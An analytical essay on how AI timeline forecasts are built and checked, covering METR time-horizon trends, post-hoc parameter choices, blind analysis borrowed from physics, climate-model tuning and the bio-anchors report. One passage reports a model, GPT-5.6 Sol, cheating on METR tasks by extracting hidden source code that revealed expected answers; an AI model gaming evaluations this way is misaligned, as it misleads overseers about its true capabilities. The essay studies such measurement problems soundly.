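| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

METR published all three, but most readers want only one. *METR Time Horizons* took the faster recent growth as the current pace but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* objected that METR's data show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was plainly more capable, though METR's confidence intervals for the two overlap substantially.

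Starting in 2024 amounts to claiming that the trend broke then. To test a claim like this, a checker can fit a line with a kink in it:

$$\log_2 H(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, $\tau$ is the date of the break, $c$ is the change in slope at that date, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If the forecaster named $\tau$ before seeing the data, the usual standard applies, and $c$ should be about two standard errors from zero.

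That standard is too lenient for a forecaster who looked at the chart before choosing a date. Noise makes any series look bent somewhere, and people notice the largest bend. In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how much stricter the test has to be. The checker calculates the test statistic for every candidate date and compares the largest with the values it would reach by chance if nothing had changed. In the standard case, where one coefficient changes and the search covers the middle 70% of the data, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to about 8.7, so the change has to be about three standard errors from zero instead of two.

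Andrews's thresholds are for long series, and METR's revised series had only 11 leading systems, so simulation is safer. A checker can generate thousands of artificial series with a constant growth rate and realistic noise, search each one for its best break, and count how often the result looks as convincing as the 2024 break. The noise also has to reflect whether shocks accumulate from one system to the next, as Farmer and Lafond assumed for technology costs. If they do, a series with no break will often drift for long enough to look as if it had one.

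Data from systems released after a break was proposed are a better test still, because nobody could have tuned the break to fit them. The 2024 break does fairly well on this test. METR's original report suggested in March 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024, an estimate that *METR Time Horizons* says came from only six data points. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling time of about 113 days. That is much shorter than 196 days and a bit longer than 89. Both endpoints are uncertain by roughly a factor of two, so the comparison supports some acceleration but doesn't settle the rate.

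Anthropic faced the same problem when it checked whether Mythos Preview marked a break in its capability index. It tried three break dates, one at each of the three previous models on its trend, and divided the slope after each break by the slope before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the latest date, Mythos Preview is the only model after the break.

Anthropic reported the whole range. It also repeated the analysis for each past release, using only the scores available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This serves a similar purpose to Andrews's stricter threshold, because it shows how easily the method finds breaks that later disappear. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upward, but said it didn't know whether the faster growth would continue. In its correction, the AI Futures Project treated Mythos Preview as a temporary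 departure from the trend. Only later models that beat Mythos Preview can show which reading is better.

### Repairing the measurements

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in how it fitted each system's curve of success against task length. Its program penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest systems, which succeed at most of METR's tasks, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated their horizons. It tended to reduce the horizons of weak systems. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

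This is clearly a repair. METR applied one rule to all the models, published a comparison of the old and new values, and recorded the dated correction in a public changelog. METR's stated reason did not involve the trend, and the penalty would have been a mistake whether horizons were growing quickly or slowly.

Those three features are a good general test. If forecasters have one rule for all the models, they can't correct only the points that bother them. Readers who have both sets of values can measure how the change affected the forecast. The reason for a change matters most when the data are later used to test the trend, because points moved to fit a trend can't be evidence for it. The redating of Mythos Preview is a post-hoc adjustment because the trend was the reason for it. It was disclosed and may well be justified, but the 3.5 months can't be used as evidence that progress is back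 on the old path.

METR's January revision meets the test less fully. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. These are good reasons unrelated to the trend, and METR published both sets of estimates. But it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, so the long-run trend combines old scores for the earliest systems with new scores for the rest.

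The new tasks also changed what METR was measuring. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates in a trend and raising the later ones makes growth look faster, even if no system has changed. METR attributed this to a slightly different mix of task difficulty, which it called a natural result of updating the tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them. The AI Futures Project then cited the switch to the new version as one reason for moving its forecasts earlier.

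METR's two revisions went in opposite directions, the first toward faster growth and the second toward slower, which is somewhat reassuring. Their combined effect since then has been small. Poleg's *Old/New* gives METR's later fitted doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, almost the same as January's 131 days.

METR also tested changes that it didn't adopt, which show how far a motivated analyst could shift the results. Most of them lowered the horizons of recent systems. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, while most other systems changed by only 5–10%. Leaving them out is defensible because a company could have trained its model on the public answers, though Anthropic told METR that it hadn't. Excluding public tasks for every system from the start would be a sound rule, but an analyst who excluded them after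 deciding that 12 hours looked too high would be making an adjustment, even though the result would be the same.

Better predictive accuracy can justify a change independently of the trend. METR normally lets each system's success curve have its own steepness. When it gave all systems the same steepness, the curves predicted held-out groups of tasks better than any alternative it tried. This method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. If METR adopted it for every system because it predicts better, the change would be a repair, even though it would lower the newest point by about 30%.

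Scoring rules can matter far more than any of this. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
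|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

At 131 days per doubling, the gap between the first and last rows equals about 20 months of progress. All three treatments have drawbacks. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

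METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. It followed that rule, published the other two results alongside, and said that none of the three was a robust measurement. It was right not to choose whichever figure looked most plausible. But it still had to judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, and it concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to assess risk when a measurement fails, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it can't count as new evidence for the trend.

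## Were the parameters chosen before or after the forecaster saw the answer?

METR already had a rule for scoring cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result couldn't influence the rule. Forecasters rarely have rules like this for the parameters they set by hand. If they choose a value after seeing the forecast date it produces, their expectations about the date can affect the choice, even when they are trying to be fair.

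Kokotajlo's simple uplift model, with its three hand-set parameters, shows how much a forecaster can change the answer by adjusting parameters within reasonable ranges. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 1.7x to 2.3x is reasonable for today's uplift, 15x to 32x for the automated coder's, and 4 to 6 months for the doubling time of uplift minus one. The wait for the automated coder can then be anything from 14 to 33 months. A forecaster who privately expects 18 months, or 30, can get that answer from reasonable values without necessarily being aware of it.

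### How physicists hide the answer

Physicists have the same problem when they decide which data to keep. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* explains that several cutoffs often give equally precise measurements but slightly different answers. Physicists who know the answers when they choose a cutoff can bias the result by about as much as its statistical uncertainty. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the same biased search for bugs in physics, where researchers keep fixing bugs until their result agrees with accepted theory, then stop looking.

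Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the result until the method is final. In an early example, the physicist F. G. Dunnington measured a property of the electron that depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to pick an arbitrary angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. KTeV, a particle physics experiment, did the same thing in software. Its program displayed

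$$x_{\text{hidden}} = \pm x + C$$

where $x$ was the real result and the program kept both the sign and the constant $C$ secret. The physicists could see how far a change in method moved the result, but not whether it moved toward the value they expected. They revealed the answer a week before announcing it.

In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued that other sciences should use blind analysis. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that researchers can keep working after they see the result, but must label the later analyses "post-blind" and treat them as less credible. Two physics papers set stricter rules. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) requires a team to agree beforehand that it will accept the result without changing any step. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*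 (2016) allows a change only if people would think the team stupid for not making it. MacCoun's rule suits forecasting best, because forecasters should fix a bug whenever they find it, and readers can still discount a change made after the forecaster saw the result.

The evidence that physicists need blinding is suggestive but limited. Roodman cites a set of particle lifetime measurements that agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, thinks the evidence for blinding is too weak to justify its drawbacks. The best-known examples of bias are measurements that stayed near an old value and later jumped to a new one. Golub points out that the jumps coincided with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that better techniques caused them. He also notes that KTeV had to reveal the hidden sign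 early because hiding it interfered with checks for systematic errors.

Another of Golub's examples weakens his argument, though he presents it as a case where blinding got in the way. In a search for a rare particle decay, physicists missed a signal that was visible from the first day because an earlier experiment had led them to expect one at least a hundred times weaker. That looks like the bias that blinding is supposed to prevent.

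Timelines forecasters probably have more reason to worry about bias than physicists do, because a biased measurement of a particle's lifetime will eventually conflict with a better one, but nobody can measure the arrival date of an automated coder until it arrives.

### Blinding a forecast that changes every quarter

Pre-registration is the other common safeguard. Researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect or examine the data, so that others can see any later changes. *Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on psychology experiments, recommends blinding as well as pre-registration. It says blinding takes at least two people, one to disguise the data and one to design the analysis.

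Neither method is easy to apply to a forecast that someone revises every quarter. The forecaster has already seen all the earlier time horizons, so they can pre-register only how they will handle the next ones. Blinding is even harder, because anyone can calculate the result of a three-parameter model on paper. With a larger model, the forecaster still knows last quarter's date and can usually guess which way each change will move it. A hidden offset like KTeV's would work only once, because the next quarter the forecaster could run the old settings and find the offset by comparing the displayed date with the published one.

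A simpler version would still help. Before new data arrive, the forecaster would record how they plan to fit the doubling time, including the first year of data and which AI systems count. They would then list the parameters they set by hand, with reasons, and a colleague would run the model only after the list was complete. The forecaster could still change parameters after that, but would publish the forecast dates from before and after the change. Readers would then know how much the later changes moved the forecast.

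Forecasters who combine several methods should also fix the weights in advance. Otherwise they can give more weight to whichever method produced the date they expected. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives physicists the same advice for when several groups analyse the same data.

### Three methods and one forecaster

The AI Futures Project's update of August 2026 came close to blinding in one respect. The project now has three ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be, based on time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. For the revenue method, it fitted an exponential curve relating revenue to capability; so far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it first builds an automated coder, and the curve converts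 that guess to a capability level.

Kokotajlo set the inputs for all three methods and got nearly the same date from each. He wrote that the methods had independently given the same answer, which he took as "some reason to be somewhat more confident" in his forecast. He said he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head. The forecasters also wrote that they had done their best not to look at results while choosing parameters, but might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They disclosed, however, that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters.

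How much the agreement is worth depends on whether the methods can be wrong in different ways. Suppose the three dates have equally large errors and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$. Averaging them is then as good as averaging

$$\frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent estimates. With no correlation, that is three estimates. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.5, and with 0.8 it is only 1.15.

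The three methods are probably highly correlated, because they use the same model for growth in computing power, progress in algorithms and the research speed-up. They differ mainly in how capable an automated coder must be. If computing power grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early, even if they agree closely.

Kokotajlo's inputs are also connected because each method relies on his own judgment about a system nobody has built, such as the uplift it would provide or the revenue its developer would have. These judgments have large effects on the forecast date. The project assumes that revenue currently grows five- to sevenfold a year, below Anthropic's recent tenfold, because it expects a slowdown. At the assumed rate, a tenfold change in the required revenue moves the date by 14 to 17 months. If Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder is near, he may choose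 lower figures for all three requirements, even without calculating the dates they produce.

Very close agreement can even suggest that the errors are not independent, as with Roodman's lifetime measurements. According to figures that a reader of the update copied from the project's website, Kokotajlo's uplift-based date has an 80% probability of falling between November 2026 and May 2031. If three methods had independent errors with a standard deviation of 18 months, their dates would all fall within three months of each other less than 1% of the time.

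The agreement does show that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent. If revenue had pointed to 2035 and uplift to 2027, he would have needed to change at least one of his guesses, and he didn't know beforehand that the two would agree. He also responded to the agreement cautiously, making his distribution only slightly narrower. He moved his date one month earlier because of a comparison between real progress and the AI 2027 scenario, but that isn't an outside check either, since he helped write the scenario.

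The project's website makes a better test possible. Lifland and Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, also set parameters for the model, so each of the three people can have a date from each of the three methods. If each person's dates are close together but differ from the other people's, the agreement between methods comes from the person setting the parameters. If everyone's uplift dates are similar and differ from the revenue dates, the methods themselves affect the results. An even stronger test would have each forecaster set the inputs for only one method, without seeing the others' work.

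### A blind estimate, partly used

Lifland had tried something closer to real blinding in 2025. His model needed a value for the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier. According to the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, he judged how hard it would be for AI to progress between various time horizons without knowing what his answers implied for the factor, and then calculated the factor from those answers.

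| Steps he compared | Implied factor | Difficulty of the later step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 hours, and 1 to 4 weeks | 0.93 | about 68% of the earlier one |
| 1 to 4 weeks, and 1 to 4 years | 0.7 | about 13% of the earlier one |

The last column can be calculated from the factors, assuming a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year. Each step is two doublings, and the later step begins between five and six doublings after the earlier one, so the factor applies between five and six times. Lifland thus expected progress to become a little easier as horizons grew from hours to weeks, and much easier as they grew from weeks to years.

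He used a median of 0.92 for all horizons. He said he didn't go as low as 0.7 because it fitted past horizons poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. But his blind estimate of 0.7 was for horizons between weeks and years, and the past data contain nothing that long, so a poor fit to horizons of seconds and minutes is evidence only against using 0.7 everywhere. He recognised that a single factor didn't match his intuitions and said he had tried other curves without finding a better one that was equally simple.

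With a current 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, a first doubling of 5.5 months and a requirement of one working year, the wait is 40 months if each doubling takes 0.92 times as long as the one before. It is 34 months if that factor is 0.93 up to a horizon of one week and 0.7 after that. Keeping the simpler curve therefore made the forecast about six months later than his blind judgments implied.

MacCoun would call the 0.92 a post-blind choice. It may still be the better value, since, as Lifland acknowledged, one person's sense of the difficulty of long projects is weak evidence. He also published the blind estimates, so readers can see the direction of his change and calculate its size, which they can't do for most hand-set parameters.

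### Do the inputs cancel?

When many people have modeled the same thing, a checker can look for tuning without knowing when anyone chose a parameter. If forecasters adjust their inputs until the output looks right, an unusually high value for one input will tend to come with a low value for another, so models with different inputs will give similar outputs.

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, applied this idea to climate models. The models matched the warming observed over the twentieth century well but disagreed about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Kiehl found that the models with higher sensitivity had lower total forcing, which is the net effect of human emissions on the Earth's energy balance. Total forcing differed by a factor of two between models. Much of that difference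 came from aerosols, small particles that mostly cool the planet. Their assumed effect varied threefold.

Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, explains the relationship with an energy balance. If $F$ is the forcing, $T$ the warming so far, $S$ the eventual warming per unit of forcing and $Q$ the heat going into the oceans, then

$$F = Q + \frac{T}{S}$$

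Knutti used 0.7°C for past warming and 0.7 watts per square metre for ocean heat uptake. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so a model that warms by 2°C per doubling needs a forcing of about 2.0 watts per square metre to match the past, and one that warms by 4.5°C needs about 1.3. Both models reproduce the twentieth-century warming but predict quite different long-term warming.

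He found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing in the next generation of models, and thought it unlikely to be due to chance. To see how much the correlation mattered, he ran a simpler climate model many times with different inputs. Selecting runs with a correlation of −0.5 made the range of simulated warming about 20% narrower than selecting runs with no correlation. At −0.8, the range for the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries shrank by more than half.

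Knutti thought it reasonable for modellers to use their knowledge of how much the planet has warmed when developing their models, as long as nobody then treated the match with past warming as independent confirmation. *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback* adds that the models match past warming for different reasons, so the match can't show which projections deserve more weight.

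Later generations of models gave mixed results. Forster, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios*, found no significant relationship between sensitivity and forcing, and no sign that modellers had adjusted aerosols to match observed trends. Some of the models warmed too much. But cancelling inputs reappeared in the next generation. Wang, Soden and colleagues (2021), in *Compensation between cloud feedback and aerosol-cloud interaction in CMIP6 models*, found that models in which clouds amplified warming more also had stronger cooling from aerosols' effect on clouds. They separated the two effects by comparing the northern and southern hemispheres, and concluded that the high-sensitivity models had too much aerosol cooling.

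A negative correlation doesn't prove that anyone tuned a model. Knutti suggested that the same assumptions about clouds and rain might affect both sensitivity and aerosol cooling. Researchers have since varied the parameters of a single model without tuning it to past temperatures, and its cloud feedback and aerosol cooling were still negatively correlated. The test can show that models agree for different reasons, but finding out why takes other evidence.

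### What the same test would need for AI timelines

The same kind of cancellation could go unnoticed in AI timelines. With today's uplift at 2x, a forecaster who chooses a doubling time of 4 months and a requirement of 39x gets a wait of 21 months. Another who chooses 6 months and 12x also gets 21 months. The two forecasts would appear to confirm each other, even though they disagree on both the doubling time and the requirement.

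To test whether differences between forecasters' inputs cancel out, a checker would need many people's forecasts of the same milestone, with every input in the same units. The checker could then combine inputs at random, such as one forecaster's doubling time with another's requirement, and calculate new dates. If the published dates were much closer together than the new ones, the differences would be cancelling out.

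A correlation of −0.5 would pass the usual test of statistical significance with about 16 independent forecasts. But the AI Futures Project has only three forecasters, who discuss their estimates with one another, and METR based its simpler model partly on other people's timelines. The changes seen so far don't suggest systematic cancellation. Kokotajlo's two changes in April 2026 both moved his date earlier. In August, his longer uplift doubling time moved the date later and his lower requirement moved it earlier, but two choices by one person are too few to establish a pattern.

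The checker would also have to set aside inputs that cancel for a good reason. A forecaster who assumes faster growth in effective compute must also assume that each doubling of the time horizon requires more of it, or the model won't reproduce the doubling time that METR measures. Climate modellers who made their inputs cancel were similarly matching measured warming. Cancelling is more worrying when no measurement connects the inputs, such as the time horizon an automated coder needs and how much easier doublings become at very long horizons. Forecasters who make inputs like these cancel can only be matching a date that they or other people expect.

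### Records that outsiders can check

A forecaster's claim to have chosen a parameter before seeing the result is hard to verify, but dated records help. The AI Futures Project has published its simulation code and the code for its main bug fix, and it has dated some of its later edits to AI 2027. Its website also has a page for Kokotajlo's forecast dated August 16, 2026, which readers can compare with his later forecasts.

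These records show when a forecaster saved a value, but not how many others they tried first. A program that automatically logged every run would show the earlier attempts. Forecasters could also send their parameters to someone outside the group before running the model, which would take a few minutes each quarter.

A change log should cover definitions as well as numbers. Until August 2026, the project's documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. The project then decided to base all its forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and edited the documentation to match. Anyone comparing the April and August dates needs to know this, because the new assumption could account for part of a change.

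Paying outsiders to find errors gives them a reason to keep looking after the forecasters have stopped. The AI Futures Project advertised a bounty for critiques of its AI 2027 model and paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson. But a critic who thinks a date is too early will mostly look for errors that made it early. A project could reduce this bias by paying critics who find errors in either direction, and by having reviewers check the code before anyone runs it with the final parameters.

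## Do forecasts keep landing on the date people already expected?

A checker can still look at the published dates when there are too few independent forecasters to test for cancelling inputs. If the models have been tuned, they should keep giving the same sensible-looking date. If only new evidence moves a forecaster's published dates, nobody should be able to predict the next revision.

The best-known accusation of this kind concerns the biological-anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was 2052.

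### From brains to a date

Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system, then looked for the year in which somebody could afford them. Her main estimate starts from the human brain, which a colleague had put at about $10^{15}$ operations per second. The cost of training a network of similar power is roughly

$$C = F \times H \times N$$

where $F$ is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, $N$ is the number of examples it has to learn from, and $H$ is the number of seconds of experience in each example. $N$ grows with the size of the network. Nobody knows $H$, because it depends on how long the system must act before it finds out whether it did well, so Cotra used three versions, from seconds to years.

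She also considered other anchors. A person who has lived for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, has used $10^{15} \times 10^9 = 10^{24}$ operations. For evolution, she added up the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons, which came to about $10^{41}$ (Scott Alexander's later account gives $10^{45}$). She then weighted the hypotheses:

| Basis for the training requirement | Weight |
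|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, short examples | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium examples | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long examples | 15% |
| Network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10% |
| One human lifetime | 5% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

The weights are set by hand. So is the tenfold increase in $F$, to $10^{16}$, which Cotra made because she expected networks to be less efficient than brains. The third important judgment is the halving time for algorithmic progress, which is how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power a task needs.

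The weights matter less than they seem to, even though they look the most arbitrary. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

### Always thirty years away

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) attacks the report through an imagined conversation with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who tried the same method in 1988. Moravec estimated that the brain performs $10^{13}$ operations per second, extended the trend in computing power, and concluded that supercomputers would match it around 2010 and that strong AI would follow. He was nearly right about the hardware, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. He also allowed for two tenfold errors in the same direction, but these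 would delay the date by only about seven years, so even his pessimistic case put strong AI before 2020.

Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of only one of them. A brain shows that general intelligence is possible with a certain amount of computation, but a builder could succeed with less or fail with far more, depending on how much they know.

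He was also suspicious of the result because Cotra's median was 32 years away, and what he called Platt's law says that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. The law is named after the writer Charles Platt, but the novelist Vernor Vinge reported Platt's point differently in 1993, saying that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecaster whose method involves enough judgments can arrive at a date that sounds reasonable without intending to.

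Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he found the framework most useful for setting bounds on when transformative AI might come, and didn't rely on it for a precise date. That answers part of the objection, since a loose bound can still hold despite an error that makes the median useless, but it doesn't explain how the median came to be 2052.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a collection going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The dates looked similar whether or not the predictor was an expert, and whether the prediction had already failed or was still pending. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it, and found no support for it.

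The most common gap between a forecast and the date it predicts is closer to twenty years than thirty, but most predictions fall outside it. Moravec predicted a date 22 years ahead. Experts who agree with amateurs may be repeating a conventional figure, though the amateurs could also have got their dates from the experts.

Even if every forecast fell near thirty years, that would be weak evidence of tuning. Suppose honest forecasts scatter evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10 and 60 years ahead. About 19% of them would land between 25 and 35 years by chance. If tuned forecasts always landed in that range, finding a forecast there would multiply the odds that it was tuned by about five. A reader who began with a 10% suspicion of tuning would end at 37%, or lower if the critic had chosen the range to fit the forecast.

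A constant gap can also come from a forecaster who never looks at the expected date. Someone who believes that AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened so far, will give a median date about 30 years away in 1990, in 2000 and in 2020. This is a poor model of technology, because it assumes that progress never brings the date closer, but the forecaster hasn't adjusted it to fit what people expect. Publication adds to the pattern, because a forecast of 300 years attracts little interest and anyone who predicts two years is soon wrong and stops being quoted.

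Recent forecasts have not followed the law. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's help with AI research to Cotra's model and got 2043, which was 20 years away. Cotra had by then shortened her own median to 2040. In November 2026, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

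### The input that failed

Comparing the report's inputs with what happened is a better way to look for tuning. Alexander did this using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which drew on measurements from the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but ignored that training runs were getting longer. Their main error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when it was about 200%.

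Cotra explained in detail in her report where the 30% came from. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained six image-recognition systems to the level that AlexNet, a landmark system, had reached in 2012. The best system of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation to reach that level, so the computation required had halved every 16 months. An older study suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months. Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than these figures suggested. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has trained, and that such a system might need progress on several separate problems. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how much slower to assume progress would be, and that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main one.

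A gain of 30% a year means a halving about every 32 months, so the adjustment roughly doubled the halving time in her main source. Her reasons implied the direction of the adjustment but didn't determine its size.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the adjustment's effect. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and the target at about twelve orders of magnitude. If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3 to the expected 3.6-fold growth, computing power contributed the remaining factor of 2.8.

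| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain in computing power | Time to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, as forecast | 2.8-fold, as forecast | 22 years |
| 1.7-fold, Hernandez and Brown without the adjustment | 2.8-fold | 18 years |
| 3.0-fold, as measured | 2.8-fold | 13 years |
| 3.0-fold | 3.6-fold, as measured | 12 years |

Cotra's own median is later than 2042 because her growth rates slow over time, as spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever. The adjustment accounts for about four of the ten years of error, and the unadjusted figure accounts for most of the rest. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made the easy improvements, and later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had worried that narrow benchmarks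 overstated progress, but hers had understated it.

The tenfold allowance for inefficient networks, which looks much more like a fudge factor, accounts for less than two years of the 22.

This looks more like an honest error than an attempt to arrive at 2052. Cotra labelled the judgment and invited readers to change it. But the misses mostly pushed the forecast later, and a forecaster who had got 2035 from the first run might have looked harder at a single paper about image classifiers. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that weakness at the time, but mentioned it only briefly in a post about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, said that the model was overconfident because it treated inputs such as this one as fixed numbers instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

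When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the date became 2030, which Astral Codex Ten says "matches the current vibes". Epoch measured the new inputs, so nobody chose them to get 2030. Even so, this match is an odd reason to trust the model, because critics were suspicious of 2052 for matching what people expected. So far the evidence has refuted a growth rate, but we don't yet know whether any of the dates was right.

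### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

In a 1987 paper on forecasting efficiency, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to test forecasters before the outcome is known, using their repeated forecasts of the same event, such as a particular year's economic growth. If an outsider can tell from a forecaster's past forecasts that the next one will be lower, the forecaster should already have lowered the current one. Nordhaus found that each revision tended to be in the same direction as the one before, which suggested that forecasters were absorbing news too slowly.

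For a probability, the rule is exact: the average of tomorrow's possible values has to equal today's.

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) derived a second test from this. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. If a forecaster moves from $p$ to $q$, the reduction in uncertainty is

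$$p(1-p) - q(1-q) = (q-p)^2 - (q-p)(1-2p)$$

The expected value of $q-p$ is zero, so the last term disappears on average, and

$$E\left[\sum_t (p_t - p_{t-1})^2\right] = E\left[\,p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\,\right]$$

If a forecaster updates rationally, the expected movement in their probability p (the sum of its squared changes) equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). A forecaster who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise. One who becomes nearly certain through small steps in one direction has probably reacted too slowly. For example, going from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps gives a movement of only 0.04, while uncertainty falls by 0.16.

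Take an invented forecaster who gives successive probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25 that some milestone will arrive by 2030. The movement is

$$0.25^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.125$$

Uncertainty fell from 0.2475 to 0.1875, a reduction of 0.06. Movement is about twice the reduction, which looks like overreaction.

But one step earlier, at 0.10, the movement was 0.1025 and the reduction was 0.1575, so the same person looked slightly slow to update. The move back to 0.25 reversed that impression, but it may have been perfectly reasonable. At 0.10, the forecaster could have been waiting for a test result with a 40% chance of raising the probability to 0.25 and a 60% chance of lowering it to zero. The weighted average of those two probabilities is 0.10, which matches the forecast before the test. The expected movement and expected reduction from the test are both 0.015, but the actual movement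 and reduction would differ under either result.

Chance matters just as much over a longer path. An ideal forecaster might start at 50%, move up or down ten points at a time with equal probability, and stop on reaching 0 or 100%. The reduction is always 0.25, and the movement averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so we can learn almost nothing from a single path. Averaging over a hundred independent questions lowers the standard deviation to 0.02, which makes the test useful.

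### Why a median can drift

AI forecasters usually publish median dates, which don't have to follow the rule. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a milestone arrives in 2028 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2048, and next month's evidence will settle which. The median today is 2028. Next month there is a 60% chance that it will still be 2028 and a 40% chance that it will be 2048, so on average it will be 2036. The forecaster can therefore expect the median to move back by eight years on average without having made a mistake. The mean date does follow the rule here, since it is 2036 today and will also be 2036 on average next month.

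Time alone also pushes the median later. If you had given a probability $q$ to the milestone arriving by now, and it hasn't arrived, the new median is the date that used to be your

$$\frac{1+q}{2}$$

quantile. With $q$ at 10%, the median moves to the old 55th percentile. Nobody has changed a parameter, and nothing has happened except that the event didn't occur.

With a long upper tail, this shift can be very large. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published these dates for the automated coder in August 2026:

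| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

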